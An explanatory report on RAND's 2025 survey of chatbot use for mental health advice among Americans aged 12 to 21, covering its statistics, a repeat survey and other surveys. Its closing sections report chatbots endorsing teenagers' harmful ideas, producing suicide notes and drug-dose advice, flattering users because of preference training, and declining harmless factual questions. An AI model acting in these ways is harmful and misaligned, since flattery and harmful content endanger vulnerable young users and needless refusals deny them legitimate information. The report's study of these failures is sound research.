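# RAND's November 2025 survey of young Americans using AI chatbots for mental health advice

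## What the survey asked and what it found

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by early 2025, 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 5.4 million people, had asked a generative AI chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous. These chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT, that write replies to what a person types. Of the young people who had asked for advice, 92.7% called it somewhat or very helpful. The paper appeared on 7 November 2025 in JAMA Network Open, a peer-reviewed medical journal. Ryan McBain works at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, and his co-authors come from RAND, Harvard Medical School, Brown University and several Boston health institutions.

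The researchers give two reasons for wanting the number. Chatbot use was growing quickly among the young, and many young people were already going without mental health care. In a year, 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode, and 40% of those received no mental health care. A major depressive episode is at least two weeks of feeling depressed, or of losing interest in daily activities, for most of the day nearly every day, along with trouble in areas such as sleep, appetite or concentration. Both percentages come from the 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs every year. SAMHSA counted 4.5 million adolescents with such an episode in that survey.

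Depression among adolescents has since become less common. SAMHSA (2026) reported a rate of 15.1% for 2025. Of the affected adolescents, 57.7% got treatment and about 42% did not. That looks like the same gap in care as before, but SAMHSA warns in *Mental Health Treatment among People Who Had a Mental Health Condition* (2025) that it changed the questionnaire in 2024 and that later treatment figures are not comparable with those for 2022 and 2023.

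Plenty of people were talking about young people using chatbots for mental health advice, co-author Ateev Mehrotra said in Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025), but to the team's knowledge "no one had ever quantified how common this was". In their letter, the researchers describe the survey as the first nationally representative one on the question.

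The survey was published as a research letter, a short format for reporting a single result. The letter is four pages long, with one table and one figure, and an online supplement gives details of the panels, the statistics and the questions. Peer reviewers read it before the journal accepted it on 28 August 2025, about five months after the last interviews. The National Institute of Mental Health, the main US government funder of mental health research, funded the study. According to McBain and colleagues, the institute had no part in designing the study, analysing the data or deciding to publish.

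### How the team ran the survey

The team surveyed young people in February and March 2025, drawing them from two probability panels, which are standing groups of survey takers recruited by random sampling of households. People cannot sign up for these panels themselves, as they can for the opt-in panels behind many cheaper online polls. The difference probably matters more than usual for a survey about chatbots, because people who volunteer for online surveys may well spend more time online than others.

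One of the two was RAND's American Life Panel. According to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*, RAND picks addresses at random from a list of all US addresses and writes to the households. One adult per household can join, and parents decide whether their children aged 12 to 17 may join too. Members answer online and receive $10 to $20 for each survey they complete.

The other was KnowledgePanel, which belongs to the polling company Ipsos and dates from 1999. Power to Decide's *Methodology Supplement* (2025), written for a different survey on the same panel, says that random selection lets researchers measure a survey's accuracy and calculate its response rate. Teenagers usually enter such surveys through their parents, which is how Ipsos recruited them for Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in Teen Experiences* (2025).

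Sources give different names for the RAND panel. It is the American Life Panel in the letter, but the American Youth Panel in Psychiatric Times' *Measuring Adolescent Use of AI For Mental Health Support* (2025), which is based on an interview with the corresponding author, Jonathan Cantor. RAND launched the youth panel in 2024 with sponsorship from the Gates Foundation. It has roughly 2,000 members aged 12 to 21, whom RAND also found by sampling addresses, according to RAND's *Preparing Students for What Comes Next* (2026). RAND recruits both panels randomly, so the discrepancy has little effect on the results.

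The team contacted 2,125 young people and 1,058 responded, a response rate of 49.8%. Respondents saw a definition of generative AI and three examples: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and My AI, the chatbot from Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The survey then covered four points:

1. whether they had ever used generative AI (yes or no);
2. whether they had sought "advice or help" from it when feeling sad, angry or nervous (yes or no);
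3. how often they sought such advice;
4. how helpful they found it (very, somewhat or not).

"Mental health advice", the phrase used in the letter's title and in nearly all coverage of it, is the researchers' label for a yes to the question about feeling sad, angry or nervous. They worded the question plainly so that 12-year-olds would understand it, and picked emotional states that commonly go with mental health needs. The question is broad enough that a boy who asked My AI what to text back after a fight with a friend and a student who consulted ChatGPT about months of panic attacks could both truthfully answer yes.

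McBain defended the survey's broad definition in RAND's podcast interview *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists* (2026). He contrasted the survey with figures from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, that count only conversations about mental health emergencies. He argued that too narrow a definition leaves out the millions of people who use chatbots roughly as they would use a friend, but acknowledged that too broad a definition also causes problems.

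### Weights, intervals and odds

All the letter's percentages are weighted, meaning that some answers count more than others so that the sample matches the population. The adjustment is large because young adults aged 18 to 21 were only 147 of the respondents (13.9%) but make up 37.0% of the population the survey is meant to describe. On average, each young adult who answered therefore represents about 103,000 people, and each minor (aged 12 to 17) about 28,000.

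Of the 1,055 respondents whose answers appear in the letter's figure, 112 (10.6%) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Weighting raises this to 13.1%, because young adults were more likely to say yes and their answers count for more. The estimate of 5.4 million is 13.1% of the 41.1 million people the whole sample represents.

A confidence interval is the range of values compatible with the data after allowing for chance in sampling. If half of 1,000 randomly chosen people say yes to a question, the usual 95% interval for the whole population runs from about 47% to 53%. With fewer people, the interval is wider. It accounts only for chance in sampling, not for any differences between the people who answered the invitation and those who ignored it. The text of the letter gives intervals only for comparisons between groups, not for the 13.1% and 92.7% figures.

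Those comparisons are adjusted odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 and 50% to odds of 1. The odds ratio between a group at 50% and a group at 20% is therefore 4, although the answer is only two and a half times as common in the first group. "Adjusted" means that a statistical model compares the groups while holding other recorded traits fixed, which in the letter were age, sex, race and ethnicity, parents' education, parents' marital status and region of the country.

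### The results

The table sets the weighted percentages beside the number of respondents behind them, which McBain and colleagues give in their figure.

| Result | Weighted percentage | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, ages 12 to 21 | 13.1% | 112 of 1,055 |
| The same, ages 18 to 21 | 22.2% | 32 of 147 |
| Users who asked at least monthly | 65.5% | 79 of 112 |
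| Users who found the advice somewhat or very helpful | 92.7% | 104 of 112 |

The 13.1% is a share of all young people in the survey's population, including those who had never used a chatbot. The share among chatbot users must be higher, but the letter does not include the number of respondents who had used generative AI.

Use rose with age. The odds of having sought mental health advice from a chatbot were 3.99 times as high among young adults as among younger adolescents (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 8.34). Chance is a poor explanation for the difference because the whole interval is above 1, but the interval is wide, and the true ratio could be a little under two or more than eight. Psychiatric News Alert's *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2025) described people aged 18 to 21 as "about four times as likely" to use chatbots this way. That treats odds as likelihood,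 and an odds ratio above 1 always exaggerates the ratio of the underlying percentages. The 13.1% average includes the young adults' 22.2%, so the rate for minors alone must be well below 13.1%.

Of the 112 users, 79 (70.5%) asked for advice at least monthly: 10 daily or almost daily, 28 at least once a week and 41 at least once a month. Another 30 chose "hardly ever", and three chose "never", though they had just said that they had sought such advice. Weighting lowers the share who asked at least monthly to 65.5%, which suggests that the young adults, whose answers weigh most, asked somewhat less often than the younger users.

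Most of the 112 users (73) found the advice somewhat helpful, while 31 found it very helpful and 8 found it not helpful. It is accurate to say that nine in ten young users found chatbots helpful, but only about a quarter of the 112 found the advice very helpful.

Apart from age, the only statistically significant difference was that Black users were less likely than White users to call the advice helpful, but that result comes from a very small group. Use did not differ significantly in the model between boys and girls, between regions or by parents' education. With only 112 users, though, the survey could have missed even fairly large differences. The 13.1% figure dates from early 2025. When the team asked again that November, with slightly different wording, 19.2% said yes (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*).

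### What the authors inferred, and the limits they state

The letter says high use likely reflects the "low cost, immediacy, and perceived privacy" of the advice, particularly for young people unlikely to get traditional counselling. It cites earlier work by Lawrence and colleagues on the opportunities and risks of language models in mental health. This explanation may well be right, but the survey did not test it. None of the four questions asked why people turned to a chatbot, or whether they had a therapist or had tried to find one. The shortage of care that prompted the survey is real, but the survey cannot show that chatbots are making up for it.

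In the podcast interview, McBain added reasons of his own: anonymity, access at any hour, and the flattering manner of many chatbots. He also argued that young people would probably stop asking if the replies were useless. Their continued use is some evidence that they get something they value, but flattery could also bring them back, and the 30 who hardly ever asked may include some who tried it once and gave up. Cantor, who was more cautious, told Psychiatric Times that advice users perceive as helpful is not necessarily clinically appropriate or of good quality. *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that he said the results "should not be interpreted as causal" and that the aim was simply to describe current use.

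The letter's warnings about risk are also commentary, drawn from other literature, since the survey collected no conversations and tested no chatbot. The researchers point out that standard benchmarks for judging chatbots' mental health advice are hard to establish and use, and that companies disclose little about the data they use to train their models. They worry most about users with intensive clinical needs.

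McBain and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They call the sample modest and advise caution in interpreting the results for the 147 young adults. People who did not respond may differ from those who did, and respondents may not have answered accurately. The results apply only to English speakers with internet access. The survey did not record which chatbot people used or what kind of advice they wanted, so it counted a question about exam nerves the same as one about self-harm. It also did not measure diagnosed mental illness, and the researchers call for future work on how many young people with mental health conditions use chatbots for mental health advice and how they fare.

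## How much weight the numbers can bear

### Most of the users were adults

It is tempting to shorten "one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21" to "one in eight teens", but for minors the short version is wrong. McBain and colleagues did not publish a rate for minors. Their other figures imply one, though:

- 13.1% of the 41.1 million young people in the survey's population is about 5.4 million users.
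- 22.2% of the 15.2 million young adults is about 3.4 million users.
- That leaves about 2.0 million users among 25.9 million minors, which is 7.8%, or one in 13.

Rounding in the published percentages could change the 7.8% figure by only about 0.1 percentage points. More than six in ten of the estimated users were 18 or older.

The unweighted counts in the letter's figure show the same increase with age. Even among those aged 15 to 17, the share is below one in eight.

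| Age | Respondents | Users | Unweighted share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 to 14 | 433 | 27 | 6.2% |
| 15 to 17 | 475 | 53 | 11.2% |
| 18 to 21 | 147 | 32 | 21.8% |

Brown University School of Public Health's announcement correctly attributes the result to "adolescents and young adults" throughout its summary. The repeat survey covered the same ages, but HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (2026) presented that survey's overall figure as one for adolescents. McBain and colleagues did the same in the conclusions of their paper on the repeat survey.

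The age split also means that the estimate of 3.4 million young adult users depends on the answers of 32 people. If five of them had said no, the national estimate would have been about 11.8% instead of 13.1%, a difference of half a million users. If five users aged 12 to 14 had said no instead, it would have fallen by only a third of a percentage point.

### Margins of error

The letter's counts are enough to work out a rough confidence interval for the 13.1%. The first step is to allow for the weights. When some answers count for much more than others, the result depends heavily on a few people, and the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision. The usual formula is:

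effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

On average, a young adult's answer has about 3.6 times the weight of a minor's, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,055 to about 730. The 95% confidence interval is then 13.1% plus or minus 2.4 points (1.96 × √(0.131 × 0.869 ÷ 730)), or roughly 10.7% to 15.5%. That is 4.4 to 6.4 million people.

The true interval is probably wider, because the formula doesn't account for young adults answering yes more often, which makes their rate harder to estimate precisely. Calculating the sampling error separately for each age group and then combining the results gives an interval of about 10.4% to 15.8%. The 147 young adults account for about four-fifths of the variance (the square of the standard error).

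Weights for traits other than age widen the interval further. Weighting the raw counts by age alone gives 13.6%, half a point above the published figure, so the other weights clearly changed the estimate. How much they reduced its precision is unknown, but in another survey of RAND's youth panel, weighting raised the variance by 26% (Schwartz, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Students Lose Interest in Math*). A similar increase here would widen the interval to about 10% to 16%.

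For the young adults alone, a simple interval around 22.2% runs from about 15.5% to 29%. Other weights would widen this interval too. The estimate for minors is more precise, with an interval of about 6.0% to 9.5%. Even if the other weights doubled its variance, the top of the interval would be about 10.2%, still below one in eight (12.5%).

The results about users come from a much smaller sample of 112 people, and age weights alone reduce the effective sample size to about 77. At that size, the share who found the advice helpful, 92.7%, has an interval of roughly 85% to 97%, which is a large majority even at the low end. The share who asked at least monthly, 65.5%, could be anywhere from about 55% to 76%.

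### The finding about Black users

McBain and colleagues found that Black users had much lower odds than White users of calling the advice helpful, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.65). They suggested that this might reflect "cultural competency gaps", meaning that chatbots may understand Black users' circumstances less well. The evidence for this is very thin because only 8 of the 112 users, across all races, rated the advice not helpful.

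The odds ratio comes from a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The number of effects such a model can estimate depends on how many people gave the rarer answer. With the categories in the letter's table, this model had to estimate at least 12 effects, including three for race and three for region, from 8 unhelpful ratings. A common rule of thumb is to have ten of the rarer answer for each effect, which would mean at least 120 unhelpful ratings.

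One or two different answers could change such a ratio considerably, as an invented example shows. The letter does not give the number of Black users, but there were 103 Black respondents, and at the sample's overall rate of use, about 11 of them would have been users. Suppose that 3 of those 11 found the advice unhelpful, compared with 5 of the other 101 users. The unadjusted odds ratio would be 0.14, close to the published one. If one of the three had answered "somewhat helpful" instead, the ratio would be 0.23, and if two had, it would be 0.52.

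The team reported 12 effects for each of two outcomes, use and helpfulness. If the 24 tests were independent, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one would reach the letter's significance level (P = .01) by luck.

The repeat survey did not confirm the finding. Its models included 184 users, 16 of them Black, and McBain and colleagues could not calculate the odds ratio because every Black user had given the same kind of answer. Statisticians call this complete separation, meaning that no finite odds ratio fits the data. McBain and colleagues do not report which answer it was, but it must have been "helpful". Only 8.3% of all users found the advice unhelpful, too few to include all 16 Black users and still leave the unhelpful ratings from other groups that the rest of the model needs. No group differed significantly from another in how helpful it found the advice.

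Sixteen people are also too few to show that Black users are happier with chatbots than others, but there is no longer much reason to cite the 0.15 figure as a finding. In the repeat survey, Black users did have higher odds than White users of asking for advice at least monthly, by a factor of 5.45, with an interval from 1.44 to 20.66. The researchers caution that the sample for this comparison was small.

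### What a yes meant

The survey asked whether respondents had *ever* sought advice from a chatbot when sad, angry or nervous, so someone who tried it once in 2023 counts the same as someone who does it every night. Of the 13.1% who had, 65.5% did so at least monthly. That is 8.6% of people aged 12 to 21, or about 3.5 million, and is a better measure of current use.

The three users who answered "never" on frequency may have misread one of the questions or meant that they no longer asked for such advice. Leaving them out would lower the 13.1% to between 12.3% and 12.9%, depending on their ages. The problem is small, but some answers in any survey are mistakes, and they matter more when the behaviour is uncommon. In the repeat survey, the lowest frequency option was "hardly ever" rather than "never".

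A bigger source of confusion is reading the 5.4 million as a count of young people with mental health conditions. It is not one, because almost everyone between 12 and 21 is sometimes sad, angry or nervous. This is easy to forget because the letter's introduction begins with untreated depression. SAMHSA counted 4.5 million adolescents with a major depressive episode, 40% of them without care, which makes 1.8 million untreated minors. The survey implies that about 2.0 million minors had asked a chatbot for advice. Because the survey had no measure of diagnosed illness, these could be largely the same people or almost entirely different ones.

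Asking about illness directly would have been harder. According to RAND's *Omnibus Surveys FAQ*, questions for the youth panel should suit a seventh-grade reading level (age 12 or 13). RAND also bars questions on suicide, self-harm and mental health conditions from surveys in which several research teams buy space. Researchers may be able to ask about these topics in a separate survey, with ethics approval and additional parental consent. McBain and colleagues say they chose plain wording to help respondents understand the questions. They do not mention RAND's rules, which may have played no part. The rules would still affect anyone repeating the survey with questions on diagnoses, and the extra consent could change which children take part.

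The survey's wording could also have missed some use. A teenager who vents to a chatbot about a break-up may not think of this as seeking "advice or help". The survey's examples included no companion apps such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, so some users of such apps may not have realised that these counted.

RAND did not ask respondents which chatbot they used or what they talked about, so the results cannot show whether one company's product is more popular or more helpful for this purpose than another's. Each user also gave only one helpfulness rating, which might cover a single exchange about an exam or two years of good and bad conversations with several chatbots.

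### Who answered

Random recruitment is the survey's great strength, and not all studies in this field have it. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used a large internet survey without random sampling. Such surveys can reach far more people for the same money, but a bigger sample does not help if the volunteers are unlike the wider population. KnowledgePanel also reaches households that are not online, because Ipsos provides a device and free internet access to those that need them, according to its *Documentation for Human Subject Review Committees* (2018). Power to Decide cites two academic comparisons of random and opt-in samples, from 2011 and 2018, to support the panel's approach.

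Still, if most people turn down random invitations, the resulting sample is not random. The letter's response rate of 49.8% counts only people who were already on a panel, which can make a large difference. In one survey of teenagers by NORC, a research organisation that runs a similar panel, 50.1% of those invited completed the questionnaire. But only 26.3% of households had agreed to join the panel, and 78% of those had stayed, so the cumulative response rate was 10.3%.

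The equivalent figure for the letter is unknown, partly because it does not show how many respondents came from each panel. For the RAND part it must be low. RAND's older panel consists of adults, as Pollard and Baird (2017), in *The RAND American Life Panel*, describe, so the minors almost certainly came from the youth panel that RAND added in 2024. Schwartz and colleagues explain how RAND built it:

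1. RAND wrote to 65,000 addresses where databases suggested that someone of about the right age lived. A fifth were in each of California, Florida, New York and Texas, and the last fifth were in the rest of the country.
2. In 5,014 of those households (7.7%), an adult joined. Of these adults, 463 were aged 18 to 21 and went straight into the youth panel.
3. RAND invited 1,026 children whose parents had agreed, including some parents who were already on the adult panel, and 631 of the children joined.

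If members of this panel answered the chatbot survey at the overall rate of 49.8%, the respondents came from at most about 4% of the addresses. The heavy sampling of four states is another reason to expect uneven weights.

A low response rate biases an estimate only when people's reasons for not responding are connected with their use of chatbots. Here the bias could plausibly run in either direction. Families who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable online than average, which would make the 13.1% too high. Young people in serious distress may have little energy for questionnaires, and if they also turn to chatbots more than others do, the figure is too low. Weighting corrects for recorded traits such as age, so it would not remove either bias.

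Minors also needed permission from their parents, who could give blanket permission or approve each survey after reading a description of it. Parents who are relaxed about technology may be more willing to agree, and their children may use chatbots more. But a child whose parents arranged the survey may worry that they will see the answers, even though RAND promises confidentiality. In the repeat survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they asked chatbots for such advice. Some young people who keep this secret will probably also hide it from a survey.

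Secrecy seems the more important of the two effects, though a precise estimate would be unwarranted. It would make the 7.8% for minors too low and exaggerate the gap between minors and young adults, who join without anyone's permission. RAND also enrols only one adult per household, so a 19-year-old living at home could join through the mailing only if no parent had taken the place. The young adults in the survey may therefore include too many who live away from their parents, and it is hard to tell whether they use chatbots for advice more or less than others.

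Finally, the results cover only English speakers because RAND runs its youth panel in English, although Ipsos has used KnowledgePanel to survey minors in both English and Spanish for Pew Research Center. Young people who speak little English might use chatbots more, since chatbots reply in many languages and a therapist who speaks theirs may be harder to find, or less, if they are less likely to have heard of chatbots. McBain and colleagues discuss the same limit in the repeat survey and leave open whether it raises or lowers the estimate. The effect on the national figure is probably small, since most people of this age in the United States speak English.

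## What a repeat survey, other surveys and tests of chatbots add

### How much use grew during 2025

In November 2025 McBain and colleagues asked young people almost the same questions again. Of the 1,727 they invited, 1,009 answered. This time 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, or about 8.2 million people. Of these, 42.8% asked at least monthly and 91.7% found the advice helpful, though only 25.0% found it very helpful. Most (63.3%) had told nobody about it, and just 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

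RAND's press release, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), reported a rise of "more than 40%" over the past year. The rise between the two surveys' percentages is 47%, but over about nine months. The repeat survey's paper dates the first survey to 2024, while the letter dates it to February and March 2025.

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points either way, so the true increase was probably between 2 and 10 points, or about 15% to 90% in relative terms.

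Changes in method could explain part of it, though:

- The question added "stressed" to "sad, angry, nervous", and plenty of students who rarely feel the other three feel stressed before exams.
- It asked about "AI chatbots" instead of "generative AI", and the examples now included Character.AI and Meta AI.
- The team used only RAND's panel and dropped KnowledgePanel. Neither paper gives results by panel, so a difference between the two panels would look like growth.
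- The age mix shifted. The letter's weighted sample represents 12.3 million children aged 12 to 14, and the repeat survey's represents 8.6 million. The country did not lose almost four million children of that age in nine months.

The last change raises the average because it counts fewer people from the youngest group, who use chatbots for advice least. With the letter's age mix, the November figure would be about 18%, and the rise would be a little under 40%.

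The table breaks the growth down by frequency and compares minors with young adults over time. The papers do neither, so the table's figures are calculated from the published percentages and population totals.

| Share of the age group | Early 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had ever asked, ages 12 to 21 | 13.1% (5.4 million) | 19.2% (8.2 million) |
| Asked at least monthly, ages 12 to 21 | 8.6% (3.5 million) | 8.2% (3.5 million) |
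| Asked less often, ages 12 to 21 | 4.5% (1.9 million) | 11.0% (4.7 million) |
| Had ever asked, ages 12 to 17 | 7.8% (2.0 million) | 15.8% (4.0 million) |
| Had ever asked, ages 18 to 21 | 22.2% (3.4 million) | 24.1% (4.2 million) |

Reported monthly use did not grow, and the additional 2.8 million users rarely ask for advice. Many young people may have tried it once or twice during 2025, or the new wording may have led people to say yes if they had once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before a test. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. Both monthly figures also have margins of error of about two percentage points, so monthly use could have risen or fallen modestly. Still, the results give little support to the idea that young people were quickly coming to rely on chatbots.

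Minors account for about 70% of the added users. Their implied rate doubled, and would still be about 14.6% if the age mix matched the letter's. In the raw counts, the share rose from 6.2% to 10.0% at ages 12 to 14 and from 11.2% to 18.5% at ages 15 to 17. Among young adults, the rise of two points could easily be due to chance, because the first figure depends on only 147 people. "One in five teens" is therefore wrong for minors, as "one in eight" was, and one in six is closer.

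The repeat survey also found a difference between the sexes that the letter had not. A quarter of girls and young women had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of boys and young men (adjusted odds ratio 2.10, 95% confidence interval 1.36 to 3.23).

### Why other surveys give such different figures

Results from other surveys vary much more. The lowest comes from the OxWell Student Survey of pupils in England, reported by Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*. *AI and Teenagers*, by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, gives a figure nine times as high for England and Wales.

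In North America, the suicide prevention charity The Jed Foundation ran a national survey with the company Surgo Health, which it describes in *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care*. The charity has also surveyed pupils in 21 US schools and school districts (The Jed Foundation, 2026). Neuroscience News covers an analysis of the Healthy Minds Study, a long-running survey of US college students. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students found that about 1 in 5* covers a study of Canadian schoolchildren.

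| Survey | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OxWell | 24,132 pupils, mostly 11 to 18 | Accessed AI for mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| Jed Foundation and Surgo Health | Over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 | Used generative AI for their mental health | 12% |
| Healthy Minds, 2024–25 | US college students | Used generative AI for mental health support | 18% |
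| Repeat survey | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 | Ever asked for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Ontario | 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 | Sought help with feelings or relationship advice | 21% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 | Used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| Jed Foundation schools | Over 5,500 pupils | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

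Wording explains a good deal of the difference between the surveys' results. Nearly everyone recognises feeling stressed, but "mental health support" sounds clinical. A 15-year-old in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would count as a user in the Jed Foundation's school survey and in the repeat survey, but he might well not have ticked the box in OxWell.

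The surrounding questions can also affect the estimate. Okechukwu and colleagues point out that many surveys ask how people use AI and offer emotional support as one use among several. OxWell asked pupils where they had gone for mental health support and listed AI beside other sources, from websites to specialist services. Okechukwu and colleagues think this made their estimate more conservative. That seems right in comparison with RAND's surveys, which first asked whether people had used AI at all, so respondents were already thinking about chatbots.

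It is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two British surveys. The Youth Endowment Fund also counted chatbots among several sources of support. NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gives the others: 22% of teenagers had used mental health websites, 18% chat groups and forums, and 15% mental health apps. Both surveys covered the past year, so the time span can't explain the gap either. (RAND's "ever" adds less than it may seem, since ChatGPT only came out in late 2022.)

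OxWell's pupils were younger, with more than half aged about 11 to 14. But even if none of those younger pupils had used AI for support, the rate among the rest would be only about 6%. The sample was also not random, because schools, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, chose to take part. Pupils answered during the school day, and a quarter of those who agreed to take part never reached the question about AI. Some pupils in distress may have given up before then. None of these factors seems large enough to produce a ninefold difference, and part of the difference remains unexplained. The true figure for English teenagers is probably between the two surveys' figures.

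Among adults, estimates of AI use for mental health support depend heavily on how researchers find their respondents. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, reviewed 19 surveys. The average was 35.8% in the 14 that did not verify respondents' identities or did not say whether they had, and 19% in the five that did verify them. One survey of 107 community members, where 47% had used AI for therapy, raised the 19% average considerably; the other four ranged from 5% to 16%. The review also cites research suggesting that AI bots may fill in 30% to 50% of responses to some online surveys.

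An opt-in panel can give startling results. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 35.2% of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI for mental health support at least once a week. In RAND's repeat survey, weekly use works out at about 3% of all young people. Adults seem very unlikely to be more than ten times as likely as teenagers and students to use chatbots for this every week. Bodner and colleagues also list an early 2026 survey of US adults by the health research organisation KFF, which verified respondents' identities. It found that 16% used AI for mental health or emotional wellbeing at all.

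For American minors, the most useful check in that review is a survey that NORC ran in April and May 2025 for Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's online safety. It found that 12% of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI for emotional or mental health support. That falls between the rates for minors implied by RAND's two surveys, although the questions differed.

More recent figures are higher, but they mostly measure chatbot use more broadly than for mental health advice. NPR reported in October 2026 that Common Sense Media had found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, as had nearly three-quarters by age 13. It also reported on a Jed Foundation survey, in which 90% of pupils had used one and nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. In a July preview of its school survey,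 the foundation had put total use at four in five. All the schools surveyed were enrolled in the foundation's own programmes, so the results may not hold for American schools in general.

### Satisfaction depends on the answers on offer

Nine in ten users in RAND's surveys called the advice helpful, compared with 55.9% in OxWell. Most of this difference probably comes from the answer scale. RAND's had no neutral option, so users with mixed feelings had to rate the advice as either slightly helpful or not helpful at all. OxWell offered "neither helpful nor unhelpful", which 31.4% chose, and only 12.8% called the support unhelpful.

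*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026), a small Belgian survey, suggests the same thing. Of 73 psychology students who had used chatbots this way, 53% found them rather or very helpful and 33% were neutral. If OxWell's neutral pupils had been forced to choose and had all picked "somewhat helpful", OxWell's figure would have been about 87%, close to RAND's. The surveys found few young users who were plainly dissatisfied. OxWell and the Belgian survey also suggest that around a third of users have no strong view either way, which RAND's scale could not show.

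### Users are often in distress, and often have other help

The letter's data could not show whether users were unwell. Several later surveys looked at this and found that users were worse off than other young people. In OxWell, pupils with more symptoms of depression and anxiety were more likely to use AI for support, as were those who had self-harmed or were often lonely. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 38% of teenage victims of serious violence and 44% of teenagers who had committed it used AI for support, compared with 23% of other teenagers. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports a University of Bath study in which students with the lowest wellbeing were more likely to rely on chatbots.

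These surveys can't show whether chatbots make users feel worse. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that unhappy people look for help, so they would be overrepresented among users even if the advice were excellent. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest unhappiness may lead to chatbot use and also result from it.

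In the repeat survey, young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to have asked a chatbot for advice (27.7%, against 19.2% overall), whereas the letter suggests that chatbots appeal particularly to those who are unlikely to get counselling. Of the 662 AI users in OxWell, 92.1% had also had some other kind of support, and nearly half had used formal services. Of the users who were asked, 63.2% still wanted more support than they had.

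Therapists may not know that their patients talk to chatbots. Of the 42 Belgian students who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist about their chatbot conversations.

The American survey by the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health had bleaker results. In that survey, 65% said they turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to use AI. The two sets of results are compatible, since a teenager can see a school counsellor and still have no one they trust to confide in.

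### Whether the advice is any good

Researchers have to examine chatbots' replies to find out whether advice that feels helpful is also sound. The best-known tests date from the summer of 2025.

RAND ran one of the tests, with McBain again as lead author. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five risk levels, according to how dangerous a direct answer could be. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and recorded whether the 9,000 replies answered it directly. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions directly, and none of the three chatbots directly answered the highest-risk ones. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the three middle levels. Gemini was the least likely to answer directly and often declined even harmless factual questions. The study appeared in *Psychiatric Services* on 26 August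 2025, the day OpenAI was sued over a teenager's suicide.

These were single questions with no conversation around them. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, tested chatbots in conversation in a study for *JMIR Mental Health* that same month. He posed as three troubled teenagers with ten chatbots, including companion and character bots, and proposed six bad ideas to each, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%). Four of the ten endorsed at least half, and none opposed all six. The study was small, was done by one person and had no human counsellors for comparison, but it tested whether chatbots will oppose a teenager's bad ideas, which matters a great deal at that age.

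The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* cites a third test, in which more than half of 1,200 prompts produced harmful content, including suicide notes and advice on drug doses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran the test. Its researchers wrote the prompts to find failures, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

Companies have since replaced the models in all three tests. The results are reasonable evidence about the advice RAND's respondents could have received in 2025, but they are not reliable failure rates for the chatbots teenagers use at the end of 2026.

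Clark's result also suggests how poor advice could earn high ratings. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which reply is better, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. This can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users. A depressed girl who wants to shut herself in her room for a month may well tick "very helpful" if a chatbot tells her that this sounds like good self-care. McBain and colleagues raise this possibility in the repeat survey's paper. Nobody has measured how much of the 91.7% sycophancy explains, and some of those users surely got sensible advice.

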